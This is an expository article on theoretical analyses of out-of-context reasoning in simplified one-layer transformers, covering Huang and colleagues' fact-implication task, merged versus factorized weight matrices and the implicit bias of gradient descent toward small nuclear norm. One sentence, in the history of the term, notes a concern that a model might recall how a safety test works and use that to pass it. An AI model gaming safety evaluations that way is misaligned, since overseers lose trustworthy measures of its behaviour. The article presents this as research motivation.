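# Out-of-context reasoning in simplified transformer models: theoretical analyses

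## Drawing conclusions from facts learned in training

In out-of-context reasoning, a language model draws a conclusion from facts it learned in training, when neither the facts nor the conclusion are in the prompt. A language model is a program that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers used in this computation. When a model reasons out of context, the conclusion has to come from the weights, because the prompt doesn't contain the facts it depends on.

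In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a language model, which means they train a finished model further on a little new text. The new text consists of three sentences: Alice lives in France, Alice speaks French, and Raul lives in France. When they then ask what language Raul speaks, the model answers French, although none of the three sentences contains that fact.

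The same procedure produces an unfounded claim when one sentence is changed. If "Alice codes in Java" replaces "Alice speaks French" and the model is asked which language Raul codes in, it answers Java, even though living in France has no bearing on anyone's programming language. Huang and colleagues call this a hallucination, using the word more narrowly than people do when talking about chatbots. They mean that the model states an implication that the training data suggested by co-occurrence but that does not follow from the fact. They propose that a single mechanism produces both the sensible answer about French and the hallucination about Java. The three sentences are a simplified example; the actual experiments, on five language models, used 100 invented names and five pairs of statements for each kind of link.

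Inferring that Raul speaks French because he lives in France is a good guess rather than a deduction, since many people in France speak another language at home. It fits what *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls the statistical generalization of facts, in which a model infers a new fact using a rule that ordinary text rarely states and that is not always true. The same paper separates "active" facts, which support such inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can recall but cannot draw inferences from in the task at hand. So a model may be able to repeat that Raul lives in France and still be unable to infer what language he speaks.

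### What the name covers

In in-context reasoning, the premises are in the prompt, which might state that a < b and b < c and then ask whether a < c. In the out-of-context version, which *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests, the model is trained on a < b and b < c, and the prompt asks only whether a < c. Models mostly did better than chance on this test but did not reason consistently. Researchers often also require the model to answer without first writing out intermediate steps (a chain of thought), and Evans includes this condition in *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*. A model that first writes "Raul lives in France" has put that fact into its own context, so its reasoning from then on is in-context.

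The term "out-of-context reasoning" dates from 2023. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on definitions that gave famous people meaningless aliases (such as xyz for Cleopatra) and on separate questions and answers about those aliases. The model could connect an alias to the person only through another document, and they called this "out-of-context learning". Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) borrowed "out-of-context" in *Taken out of context* and gave the first definition of out-of-context reasoning. They worried that a model might recall from its training data how a particular safety test works and use that knowledge to pass it.

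In Berglund and colleagues' toy version, one set of training documents stated that a company named Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot, and another set stated that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt then asked how Latent AI's system would reply to a question about the weather, and the correct reply was in German. The models failed with plain fine-tuning. After the researchers added paraphrases of each description to the training data, the models succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded when it named only the company.

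The term has since broadened considerably. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer by one of Berglund's co-authors, applies it whenever a model reaches a conclusion through non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the context window. For example, a model asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born may answer "Camilo José Cela" straight away. It has presumably combined two facts, her birth in 1989 and the 1989 prize, without writing either down. The primer also includes arithmetic without intermediate steps, and a model that describes itself as risk-loving after fine-tuning on risky financial choices in which the word "risk" never occurs. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) also applies the term to an experiment in which a model learned to give 19th-century names for birds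 and then answered questions in general as if it came from the 19th century.

Evans grants that other definitions exist. He defines out-of-context reasoning by where the reasoning happens, whereas the theoretical work defines it by where the facts are. A long multiplication with no steps written out therefore meets his definition but not the theorists', because the numbers are all in the prompt. Huang and colleagues analyse only a small part of out-of-context reasoning, involving one fact about a person and one further thing that goes with that fact.

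### The task in symbols

To prove anything about Raul, Huang and colleagues first strip the case of its English. Each statement becomes a triple (s, r, a), made up of a subject s, a relation r and an answer a, as in (Raul, lives in, Paris). There are only two relations. The relation r₁, "lives in", takes a fact as its answer, and the relation r₂, "speaks", takes an implication. There are n possible facts, b₁ to bₙ, and n possible implications, c₁ to cₙ, and the two lists match one to one. Whoever has the fact bᵢ also has the implication cᵢ:

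(s, r₁, bᵢ) ⇒ (s, r₂, cᵢ), for every subject s.

If b₁ is Paris and c₁ is French, the rule is that people who live in Paris speak French. Many subjects can live in the same city, but cities and languages are paired one to one.

The subjects come in two kinds. A training subject appears in the training data with both its fact and its implication. A test subject appears there with its fact only, and the test asks for its implication. This gives four blocks of data, three for training and one for testing. The smallest version worth drawing has two cities, two languages and four people:

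| | Fact | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Training subjects | Alice lives in Paris; Greta lives in Berlin | Alice speaks French; Greta speaks German |
| Test subjects | Raul lives in Paris; Omar lives in Berlin | Raul speaks French; Omar speaks German (kept out of training) |

The model trains on six of the eight statements. Only one mentions Raul, and it says that he lives in Paris, so the training data doesn't include his language. If the model still ranks French first for Raul, and gives the right language reliably across many names and cities, the answer must have come from the other people who live in his city, in this case Alice.

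In their run with a small model, Huang and colleagues used 80 subjects and 20 fact-implication pairs, with four subjects per pair. Only one of the four was a training subject, so the model trained on 80 facts and 20 implications and was tested on 60 questions it had not seen. They write the numbers of training and test subjects per pair as m_train and m_test, which were one and three in this run.

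The symbolic task deliberately omits some of what makes the English version interesting. Every subject, relation and answer is a single token, and the small model has no pretraining. A large model has seen Paris and French together many thousands of times before fine-tuning, which might help it answer correctly about Raul, and the symbolic task rules out this influence. It also removes the difference between speaking French and coding in Java. Because the two tasks differ only in their token labels, any theorem about the first also holds for the second.

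The symbolic world is simpler than the real one in other ways too. Its rule has no exceptions, whereas some residents of real cities do not speak the local language. Every city also has the same number of residents and the same number of training subjects among them. That assumption makes any two fact-implication pairs interchangeable, and one of the later proofs relies on it.

### How training sets the weights

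Like large models, the small model learns by predicting the next token. Its input is a subject s, a relation r and an end-of-sequence marker, and the token it must predict is the answer. For each candidate answer a, it computes a score, or logit, written f((s, r), a). A higher score makes the model more likely to predict that answer. The architecture, here a single attention layer, determines how the model computes this score from its weights.

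Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a further step turns them into probabilities. This step is the softmax. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, which makes everything positive, and divides by the total, which makes the results add up to one:

p(a | s, r) = exp f((s, r), a) / Σ exp f((s, r), a′),

where the sum runs over all the answers a′, facts and implications alike. Suppose that for "Alice speaks" the model gives French a score of 3, German a score of 1, and Paris and Berlin 0 each. The exponentials are roughly 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1, which add up to 24.8, and French gets a probability of about 0.81.

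Training usually measures how bad a prediction is with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. For Alice this is −log 0.81, or about 0.21. If all four scores double, the probability of French rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to about 0.02. Larger scores in the same proportions would lower the loss further, but no finite scores bring it to exactly zero, because the wrong answers always keep some probability. Training can therefore always reduce the loss a little more by changing the weights.

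The loss on the test questions works the same way. If a model has learned from Alice and Greta that "speaks" calls for a language, but hasn't learned which language goes with Raul, it splits its probability evenly between French and German, and its loss on the question is log 2, about 0.69. With 20 languages, the loss would be log 20, about 3. A model that has only memorized its training data can do no better than this on average, so the test loss distinguishes memorizing from inferring quite clearly.

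Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the training loss. Write θ for all the weights together and L(θ) for the average loss over the training statements. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list with one number per weight, and each number gives the rate at which the loss rises when that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction, then computes the gradient afresh and repeats:

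θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

with η a small number that sets the length of the step. For proofs it is often easier to let the steps shrink towards nothing, so that the weights travel along a smooth curve with dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This idealized version has the name gradient flow, and Huang and colleagues use it for much of their analysis. In either version L contains only the three training blocks. "Raul speaks French" contributes no term to the loss, and no step of the procedure ever rewards the model for getting it right.

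All of this also applies to a model with billions of weights, but the formula for its loss is so complicated that researchers have to run the training to find out where it ends. If the model has only one layer and the language only a few dozen symbols, the formula is short enough to analyse with pen and paper. Theorists can then calculate which weights training tends towards, and use those weights to work out how the model will answer a question outside its training data.

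Other questions about stored knowledge can be analyzed in the same way. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) studies when fine-tuning makes facts from earlier training available under a new form of question. It proves that fine-tuning need not revisit every fact if it covers enough of the patterns through which the model first encoded them; with too little coverage, stored facts can remain inaccessible. The theorem gives explicit bounds on the error, which no experiment on a large model could supply, but the proof holds only for the small model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own work and leave transformers with several layers to future work.

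Many settings of the weights fit the six training statements. Some rank French first for Raul, some rank German first, and some score the two languages equally. Each group includes settings that bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the loss alone doesn't favor any group. The calculation therefore has to explain why gradient descent arrives at weights that also give the right answer to a question the model never trained on.

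## How a one-layer transformer stores facts, in one matrix or two

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models, and its attention layers carry information from one token to another. To predict the word after "Raul speaks", the model has to combine what its weights store about Raul and about "speaks". An attention layer does this with four matrices, grids of trainable numbers.

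The query and key matrices determine how much weight each token gets. The query matrix turns the last token of the prompt into a list of numbers, and the key matrix turns every token into another list of the same length. A token's attention weight is the dot product of the two lists, computed by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The value and output matrices determine what each token contributes to the answer. The value matrix turns each token into another list, the layer multiplies each of these lists by its token's attention weight and adds up the results, and the output matrix turns the total into a score for every possible next token.

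Huang and colleagues keep these four matrices and remove almost everything else. Their model has a single layer, whereas a full transformer stacks many. That layer has one attention head, which is one set of the four matrices, instead of several working side by side. It also has no MLP, the small network that normally follows attention and processes each token on its own. Its attention is linear, which means it uses the attention weights as they are instead of passing them through a softmax.

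Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's own position and zeros everywhere else. Large models instead use learned vectors, in which related words tend to have similar entries. One-hot vectors for different tokens don't overlap, even for related words like Paris and French. Using one-hot vectors also makes the hidden size d, the number of entries in each vector, equal to the vocabulary size.

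Finally, they merge the key and query matrices into a single matrix, W_KQ. The whole model then fits on one line:

f(X) = W_O W_Vᵀ Xᵀ X W_KQ x_T.

Here X holds the tokens of the prompt, one per row, x_T is the last token, and the raised ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left, using the prompt "Raul", "speaks" and the end marker. Because x_T is one-hot, W_KQ x_T is a single column of W_KQ, with one number for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying by X keeps only the three numbers for the tokens in the prompt, which are the attention weights. Multiplying by Xᵀ puts each weight at its token's position in a list as long as the vocabulary, with zeros elsewhere. The product W_O W_Vᵀ, the output-value matrix, then turns this list into scores.

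### A table of scores

Multiplying a matrix by a list that is almost all zeros just adds up a few of its columns. If W stands for the output-value matrix and W(a, z) for its entry in the row of answer a and the column of token z, the score of an answer is a weighted sum of three entries, one each for the subject, the relation and the end marker. To simplify the analysis, Huang and colleagues hold attention fixed, with equal weight on the subject and the relation. The score becomes

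f((s, r), a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r).

The end marker is left out, which loses nothing, because it appears in every prompt and the relation columns can include anything it would have added.

So the model is a lookup table. To score French as the answer to "Alice speaks", it finds the row for French, takes the entry under Alice and the entry under "speaks", and adds them. Here is such a table for the four people from the earlier example, with invented numbers:

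| | Alice (training) | Greta (training) | Raul (test) | Omar (test) | lives in | speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (fact) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Berlin (fact) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| French (implication) | 1 | 0 | **?** | **?** | 0 | 2 |
| German (implication) | 0 | 1 | **?** | **?** | 0 | 2 |

For "Alice speaks", French scores 1 + 2 = 3, German 2, Paris 1 and Berlin 0. For "Alice lives in", Alice's column stays the same, and Paris scores 3, Berlin 2, French 1 and German 0. Alice's column therefore holds both her city and her language, and the relation's column determines which of the two scores higher.

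The table has two kinds of rows (facts and implications) and three kinds of columns (training subjects, test subjects and relations), which makes six blocks. The four question marks form the test-implication block, which links test subjects to implications. No training statement has French or German as the right answer for Raul or Omar, but training still affects this block. When the model trains on "Raul lives in Paris", French and German are among the wrong answers, so gradient descent lowers both of their entries under Raul. If the two entries start out equal, it lowers them by the same amount, which doesn't favor either language.

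With zeros for the question marks, the model completes all six training statements correctly, but "Raul speaks" gives French and German 2 points each. With a 1 for French under Raul and a 1 for German under Omar, it gets all six statements and both test questions right. Swapping those two ones makes both test answers wrong but leaves the training completions correct.

No other part of the table can make up for a blank test-implication block. The lead of French over German for Raul is

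[W(French, Raul) − W(German, Raul)] + [W(French, speaks) − W(German, speaks)].

The second bracket is the same for everyone, so it can favour one language for all speakers, but it can't favour French for Raul and German for Omar. Only the entries under their own names can produce different answers for the two of them.

The model can't work out Raul's language in two steps, from Raul to Paris and then from Paris to French, as a person probably would. Paris never appears in a prompt, so the model never uses the column for Paris, and it has no second layer that could take "Paris" as input. Earlier theory had found that transformers need at least two layers of attention to reason in several steps, and Huang and colleagues describe their one-layer model's method as a shortcut around that limit. If the model gets Raul's language right, training must have written French directly into Raul's column.

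### Two matrices in place of one

The table W is the product of the output matrix W_O and the value matrix W_V, and there are two ways to train it. In the merged model, W is a single matrix, and gradient descent adjusts each entry directly. In the factorized model, as in real transformers, gradient descent adjusts W_O and W_V, and their product determines the table.

Both W_O and W_V have d rows, one per token, and d_h columns, where d_h is the inner dimension. Each answer a has a list of d_h numbers in W_O, each prompt token z has one in W_V, and the table entry W(a, z) is the dot product of the two lists. For example, if the inner dimension is 2, Paris and French can have the list (1, 0) in W_O, and Berlin and German (0, 1). In W_V, Alice and Raul can have (1, 0), and Greta and Omar (0, 1). The dot products then reproduce the subject columns of the table above, with the question marks filled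 in correctly. No entry of this table can change alone, because changing a number in the list for French changes French's score with every subject whose list is nonzero in that position. The explanation of the two models' different behaviour will start from this dependence between entries.

Huang and colleagues prove that the factorized and merged models can represent the same tables, provided the inner dimension is at least as large as the hidden size (d_h ≥ d). The merged model can represent any table the factorized one can, because its matrix can be set to the product of W_O and W_V. Both models then compute the same score for every answer to every prompt.

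The other direction starts from an arbitrary table W and has to split it into two factors. The proof uses the singular value decomposition, a standard result which states that any matrix is a sum of simple patterns:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each u is a list with one number per row of the table, and each v is a list with one number per column. The product uvᵀ is a table in which each entry is its row's number times its column's number. The squared entries of each list add up to one. The u's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the v's. The positive numbers σ are the singular values, which measure how strongly each pattern uvᵀ contributes to the table. The number of patterns, r, is the rank of the matrix and can't exceed d.

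With the question marks filled in correctly, the sixteen numbers in the small table's subject columns are the sum of two patterns, so the rank is 2. The pattern for Paris residents has u = (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 over Paris, Berlin, French and German, and v = (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 over Alice, Greta, Raul and Omar. The entries of uvᵀ are ½ where a Paris resident's column crosses the row for Paris or French, and a singular value of 2 scales them to 1. The pattern for Berlin residents works the same way, with the same singular value.

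W can be split by sharing each singular value equally between the two factors. Column i of W_O is √σᵢ uᵢ, column i of W_V is √σᵢ vᵢ, and any remaining columns are zero. All r patterns fit because r ≤ d ≤ d_h. In the product, the two square roots multiply to σᵢ, so the sum is exactly W. For the small table, this gives the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) from before. The two models then give the same scores on every input, so they have the same training and test loss, and each can represent any function the other can.

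A simpler proof uses W itself as the output matrix and the identity matrix as the value matrix. The singular value decomposition also shows that the inner dimension only has to be as large as the rank of W. The factorization is never unique. Doubling every number in W_O and halving every number in W_V leaves W unchanged, so many settings of the factorized model correspond to one setting of the merged model.

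Because the two forms can express the same functions, theorists have often used the merged one, which has fewer weights and a simpler gradient. Huang and colleagues list several examples, including *Scan and Snap* by Tian and colleagues (2023), on the training of one-layer transformers; a 2024 paper by Nichani and colleagues on factual recall; and a 2024 paper by Zhu and colleagues on the reversal curse (a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A"). Four of Huang's co-authors also worked on the reversal-curse paper, so their advice to merge the matrices only with caution applies to their own earlier work too. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) studies the same problem with separate output and value matrices, and fixes the key-query matrix at zero so that only those two are trained.

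The model in this section still merges its key and query matrices. Huang and colleagues cite two earlier groups who found that this merger, too, changes the course of training. The merger is harmless while attention stays fixed, but it becomes a limitation once attention is trainable.

### The toy experiment

To test whether using one matrix or two matters in practice, Huang and colleagues trained both models on the earlier task with 80 subjects and 20 fact-implication pairs. The vocabulary has 123 tokens (80 subjects, two relations, 40 answers and the end marker), and the hidden size and inner dimension are both 128. The merged model's matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights, and the factorized model's two matrices have twice as many in total. Because the inner dimension equals the hidden size, the equivalence proof applies in full.

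They trained for 20,000 steps with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, using AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and usually also shrinks all the weights a little at each step. The theory concerns plain gradient descent, so the experiment is not an exact test of it. The paper also doesn't give the starting values of the weights in these runs. This could matter in the merged model, because the training data has little effect on the test-implication block, and large random starting values there might survive to the end of training.

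Both models reached a training loss of practically zero. The factorized model's loss on the 60 test questions also fell to about zero, while the merged model's stayed high.

The difference is visible in the trained output-value matrices. Only 40 rows and 82 columns of each matrix affect the predictions, since the other rows belong to tokens that are never candidate answers and the other columns mostly to tokens that never appear in a prompt. Huang and colleagues plotted this part as a heatmap, ordering the subjects so that each successive group of 20 columns contains one resident of each city. When a matrix matches people correctly to cities or languages, its large entries therefore form a diagonal line within each group.

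In the merged model, the 20-by-60 test-implication block was zero. The model had stored a city for all 80 people and a language for the 20 training subjects, but no language for the other 60. Its average test loss therefore can't fall below log 20, the level for a model that has only memorized. The factorized model showed similar patterns in the training and test blocks. It had a language entry in the right row for each of the 60 people whose language was missing from the training data.

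The models defined for this experiment also include a trainable key-query matrix, which the simple lookup formula leaves out, but this doesn't change how to read the heatmaps. Since the last token is always the end marker, attention contributes a single number per subject, which multiplies the subject's whole column. That number can scale the column or reverse its sign, but it can't create a difference between French and German where the column has none.

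Huang and colleagues also varied the inner dimension, trying 3, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 128 while keeping the hidden size at 128. They report that the factorized model could infer unseen implications with an inner dimension as small as 4, when its output and value matrices have a total of 1,024 weights. These runs were easier than the main experiment in one respect, because three of the four subjects for each fact were training subjects, instead of one.

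Four numbers per token are enough for 20 cities and 20 languages. One number can separate cities from languages, and the other three can give each city-language pair its own direction in space, like 20 pins stuck in a ball. A person's list then points the same way as the lists for their own city and language, and its dot product with those lists is larger than with any others.

In the main experiment, an inner dimension of 128 lets the factorized model represent every possible table, including one that stores 80 cities and only 20 languages, with zeros for the missing languages. Limited capacity therefore can't explain why the model generalizes. It might force a model with a much smaller inner dimension to generalize, because an inner dimension of 4 limits the table to rank 4, and the table with missing languages has a much higher rank. Multiplying the factorized model's trained W_O and W_V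 gives a single matrix that ranks the right language first for all 60 test subjects. The merged model could have held that matrix, but training produced a different one.

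## Why gradient descent favours weights with a small nuclear norm

Implicit bias is a training algorithm's tendency to reach one kind of solution among many that fit the data equally well. Huang and colleagues attribute the different results of the merged and factorized models to an implicit bias that depends on which weights gradient descent adjusts. Their derivation relies on an older theory of what happens late in training, once a model gets every training example right.

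### Weights that never stop growing

Once a table ranks every right answer first, scaling up all its entries by the same factor always lowers the cross-entropy loss. Linear models compute their scores as weighted sums of their inputs. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if some choice of weights lets such a model rank every right answer first, then gradient descent with small enough steps brings the loss towards zero and makes the weights grow without limit, from any starting point.

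Suppose the weights w\* classify every example correctly. Adding a small multiple of w\* to any finite weights improves the score on every example and so lowers the loss. The gradient therefore can't be zero at any finite weights. But gradient descent with small steps on a smooth loss always brings the gradient towards zero, so the weights must go to infinity.

Squared-error loss, which penalizes a model's distance from a target number, instead reaches its minimum at finite weights, and training stops there. On a linear problem with too few data to determine the weights, gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

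With cross-entropy, the weights never settle on final values, but their direction, meaning the proportions between them, can settle. The direction alone determines the ranking of answers, because multiplying the whole table by ten leaves French ahead of German wherever it was already ahead.

### Why the smallest margin decides

The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one:

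h₍ₛ,ᵣ₎,ₐ′(W) = f((s, r), a\*) − f((s, r), a′),

where a\* is the correct answer for subject s and relation r, and a′ is a wrong one. For "Alice speaks" in the small table from before, French has margins of 1, 2 and 3 over German, Paris and Berlin. Every training statement has one margin for each wrong answer. The main experiment had 100 training statements and 40 possible answers, which makes 3,900 margins, and the model gets everything right when all of them are positive.

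Once the margins are large, the loss on a statement is approximately the sum of e⁻ʰ over its wrong answers, where h is the margin for each wrong answer. Margins of 1 and 2 contribute about 0.37 and 0.14, which are similar amounts. If the weights grow until the margins are 10 and 20, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much as the second. Almost all of the gradient then comes from the smaller margin, so gradient descent mostly increases that margin. The weights therefore drift towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given size.

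Soudry and colleagues prove that a linear model's direction converges to this direction, which is the one that a support vector machine (SVM), an older classification method, computes directly. We can define it either by fixing the size of the weights and maximising the smallest margin, or by requiring every margin to be at least 1 and minimising the size of the weights. The two definitions are equivalent, and the theorems about the toy task use the second.

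The factorized model isn't linear in its weights, because each score involves products of a number in W_O and a number in W_V. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove a more general theorem that covers it. The theorem applies to any model in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies every score by cᴸ, for some fixed L. With attention held fixed, L is 1 for the merged model and 2 for the factorized one. Lyu and Li define the normalized margin as the smallest margin divided by the Lth power of the size of the weights. They show that once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never falls. The smoothed and exact versions approach the same limit.

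The loss is "low enough" when it guarantees a correct answer on every example. For cross-entropy, a total loss below log 2, about 0.69, is sufficient. Huang and colleagues assume only that the average loss falls below 1. This is too weak, because a model that knew all 80 cities and guessed among the 20 languages would satisfy it with an average loss of about 0.6. This matters little for their experiment, where the training loss fell to practically zero in both models.

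### Measuring size in one matrix or two

In these theorems, the size of a model is the sum of the squares of the weights that gradient descent adjusts. For the merged model, that sum is the squared Frobenius norm of W, ‖W‖_F². For the factorized model, it is ‖W_O‖_F² + ‖W_V‖_F², which depends on how W is factored into W_O and W_V.

The simplest case is a table with a single entry, 6, which is the product of two numbers. Splitting it as 1 × 6 costs 1 + 36 = 37, and 2 × 3 costs 4 + 9 = 13. The cheapest split is √6 × √6, which costs 12, or twice the entry itself. For whole matrices, the cheapest split costs twice the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values:

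min (‖W_O‖_F² + ‖W_V‖_F²) = 2‖W‖\*, over all pairs with W_O W_Vᵀ = W,

provided the inner dimension is at least the rank of W. Huang and colleagues adapt their proof from a 2010 paper by Recht and colleagues. A direct proof starts from the singular value decomposition, with the patterns uᵢ and vᵢ and the singular values σᵢ. Since the u's are perpendicular and have length one, as do the v's,

σᵢ = uᵢᵀ W vᵢ = (W_Oᵀuᵢ) · (W_Vᵀvᵢ).

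Call the two lists in this dot product pᵢ and qᵢ. The squared length of pᵢ − qᵢ can't be negative, so pᵢ · qᵢ is at most ½(|pᵢ|² + |qᵢ|²). Adding this up over all the patterns gives

‖W‖\* = Σ pᵢ · qᵢ ≤ ½(Σ|pᵢ|² + Σ|qᵢ|²) ≤ ½(‖W_O‖_F² + ‖W_V‖_F²).

The last step holds because the pᵢ are the components of W_O along certain perpendicular directions, so their squared lengths add up to at most the sum of W_O's squared entries. The same is true of the qᵢ and W_V. For any split, the squared entries of the two factors therefore sum to at least 2‖W‖\*. The split from the earlier proof of equal expressive power reaches this minimum. It divides each singular value equally between the factors, so column i of each factor has squared length σᵢ.

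The nuclear and Frobenius norms can rank the same tables differently. Suppose two tables each have rows for French and German and columns for two people. The first has a 1 for French under the first person, a 1 for German under the second, and 0s elsewhere, so both its singular values are 1. The second has a 1 for French under both people and 0s elsewhere, so its only nonzero singular value is √2. The Frobenius norm is √2 for both tables, because it depends on the sizes of the entries but not their positions. The nuclear norm is 2 for the first table and about 1.41 for the second.

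The factorized model can represent the second table with smaller weights than the first because both people can use the same position in their lists of numbers, and the number for French in that position is stored only once. In the merged model, every entry is a separate weight, so sharing a pattern doesn't reduce the total. Minimizing the nuclear norm therefore favours tables built from a few shared patterns.

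### What the theorem covers

Huang and colleagues' first theorem sets out a minimization problem for each model. For the merged model, it is

minimize ½‖W‖_F² subject to h₍ₛ,ᵣ₎,ₐ′(W) ≥ 1,

with one constraint for every training statement and every wrong answer to it. For the factorized model, the constraints are the same with W = W_O W_Vᵀ, and the problem is

minimize ½(‖W_O‖_F² + ‖W_V‖_F²), which yields the same W as: minimize ‖W‖\*.

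The main text of their paper squares the nuclear norm in both this problem and the identity behind it, but the appendix proves the identity without the square. The appendix is right, because doubling W requires factors only √2 times as large, so the smallest sum of squares doubles, while the square of the nuclear norm would quadruple. The difference doesn't change which matrix solves the problem, because the nuclear norm is never negative and any matrix that minimizes it also minimizes its square.

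Lyu and Li's result guarantees that every limit direction of the weights is the direction of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point. A limit direction is one that the weights keep returning to, ever more closely, as training continues. A KKT point satisfies all the constraints, and the gradient of the quantity being minimized is a sum of non-negative multiples of the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality. To a first approximation, no small move that respects the constraints can then make the weights smaller. KKT points are the equivalent, in constrained problems, of points where the gradient is zero. Such a point may be a global minimum, a local minimum, or neither, so the theorem does not state that training solves both problems.

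For the merged model, this is enough to show that the direction of W converges to that of the global minimum. The problem is convex, with a bowl-shaped objective and constraints that are linear in W, so every KKT point is a global minimum. That minimum is also unique, so all the limit directions must coincide. Huang and colleagues rely on a conjecture about the dataset for this last step, but it already follows from the uniqueness of the minimum.

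The factorized model's constraints involve products of weights, which makes its optimization problem non-convex. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives a small example of what can go wrong. A network with four weights computes the score a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ and is trained to make this score positive on a single example, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. If training starts with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0, then a₂ and b₂ stay at zero, because the gradient of each weight is proportional to the other weight in its pair.

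The network therefore grows along the first pair only. Reaching a margin of 1 with that pair takes a₁ = b₁ = 1, which gives a sum of squared weights of 2. Using the second pair instead would take a₂ = b₂ = 1/√2, which gives a sum of 1. Shifting even a little weight from the first pair to the second lowers the sum, so the KKT point that training finds isn't a local minimum. But changing only a₂ or only b₂ doesn't help. Vardi and colleagues prove that, for linear networks with two classes, any improvement on a KKT point that training reaches must change at least two layers at once.

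This failure depends on missing connections between the layers and on weights that start at exactly zero. The factorized model has no missing connections. Vardi and colleagues prove that when a similar network, a fully connected linear one with any number of layers, learns to separate two classes, gradient flow converges in direction to a global minimum.

A network for two classes needs only one score, whose sign gives the class. The product of its weight matrices is then a single row, which has only one singular value, so its nuclear norm and Frobenius norm are equal. For two classes, the case where the proof is complete, splitting a matrix into two factors therefore doesn't change the direction that training favours, and the contrast between the two models can't arise.

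The toy task has many possible answers instead of two classes. Huang and colleagues conjecture that, under mild conditions, the factorized model also converges to a global minimum there, but they leave the proof to future work. The theorem shows that training approaches KKT points of a problem whose global minimum has the smallest nuclear norm, but it does not rule out training ending at another KKT point. Their later results about test questions describe the global minimum, so they apply to trained models only if the conjecture holds or the run happens to end there.

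### Norm or rank?

The idea that training two factors keeps the nuclear norm of their product small comes from an earlier paper, *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), by Gunasekar and colleagues. The paper concerns regression, where the model has to match given numbers under squared-error loss, and in that setting the idea turned out to be wrong in general. A typical problem is matrix completion, where some entries of a matrix are known and the task is to fill in the others.

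Gunasekar and colleagues trained factors large enough to represent any matrix, so the factorization did not restrict the possible solutions. Gradient descent still tended to find solutions with a low nuclear norm. They conjectured that with small enough steps and starting weights close enough to zero, gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, and they proved this in a special case.

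Within two years, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), by Arora and colleagues, cast doubt on the conjecture. In its experiments, factorized models consistently did better than direct minimization of the nuclear norm in some settings, which suggested a stronger bias towards low rank than the conjecture allowed for. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then proved that on some natural matrix completion problems, training drives every norm to infinity. According to *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), this happens with probability at least one half over random starting weights, however small, while the rank essentially falls to its minimum.

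A two-by-two matrix shows how low rank and a small nuclear norm can conflict. Suppose the top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry, x, is unknown. The nuclear norm is √(x² + 4), which is smallest when x = 0. Both singular values are then 1, so the matrix is as far from rank 1 as it can be. When x = 10, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is nearly rank 1, but its nuclear norm is about five times as large. As x grows further, the matrix gets closer to rank 1.

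In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) also constructed a counterexample to the conjecture and proposed a different account of what training does. They show that, under some assumptions, gradient flow from extremely small weights follows the same course as a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning. This procedure searches for the best solution of rank 1, then of rank 2, and so on, until the loss reaches its minimum.

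Gradient descent favours weights with a small nuclear norm because a factorized model's patterns at first grow exponentially, each at its own rate. In the simplest case, where every entry of the matrix is known, a pattern with initial strength α and final strength μ stays near zero until about time log(1/α)/(2μ), then rises quickly to μ. If α is one in a million, a pattern of final strength 2 appears at about time 3.5 and one of final strength 1 at about 6.9. Between those times, the matrix is almost exactly rank 1.

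These objections don't carry over directly to the toy task, because the norm enters the argument differently there. In regression, many finite matrices fit the known entries exactly, and training stops when it reaches one of them. Which one it reaches depends on the path training takes, and the idea that this matrix would have a small nuclear norm was a guess. In classification, the weights keep growing, and a theorem connects their direction with the sum of their squares. The nuclear norm then follows from the algebra of factoring a matrix into two. Every norm goes to infinity whenever cross-entropy training succeeds, but this doesn't undermine the theorem, which concerns only the proportions between the weights.

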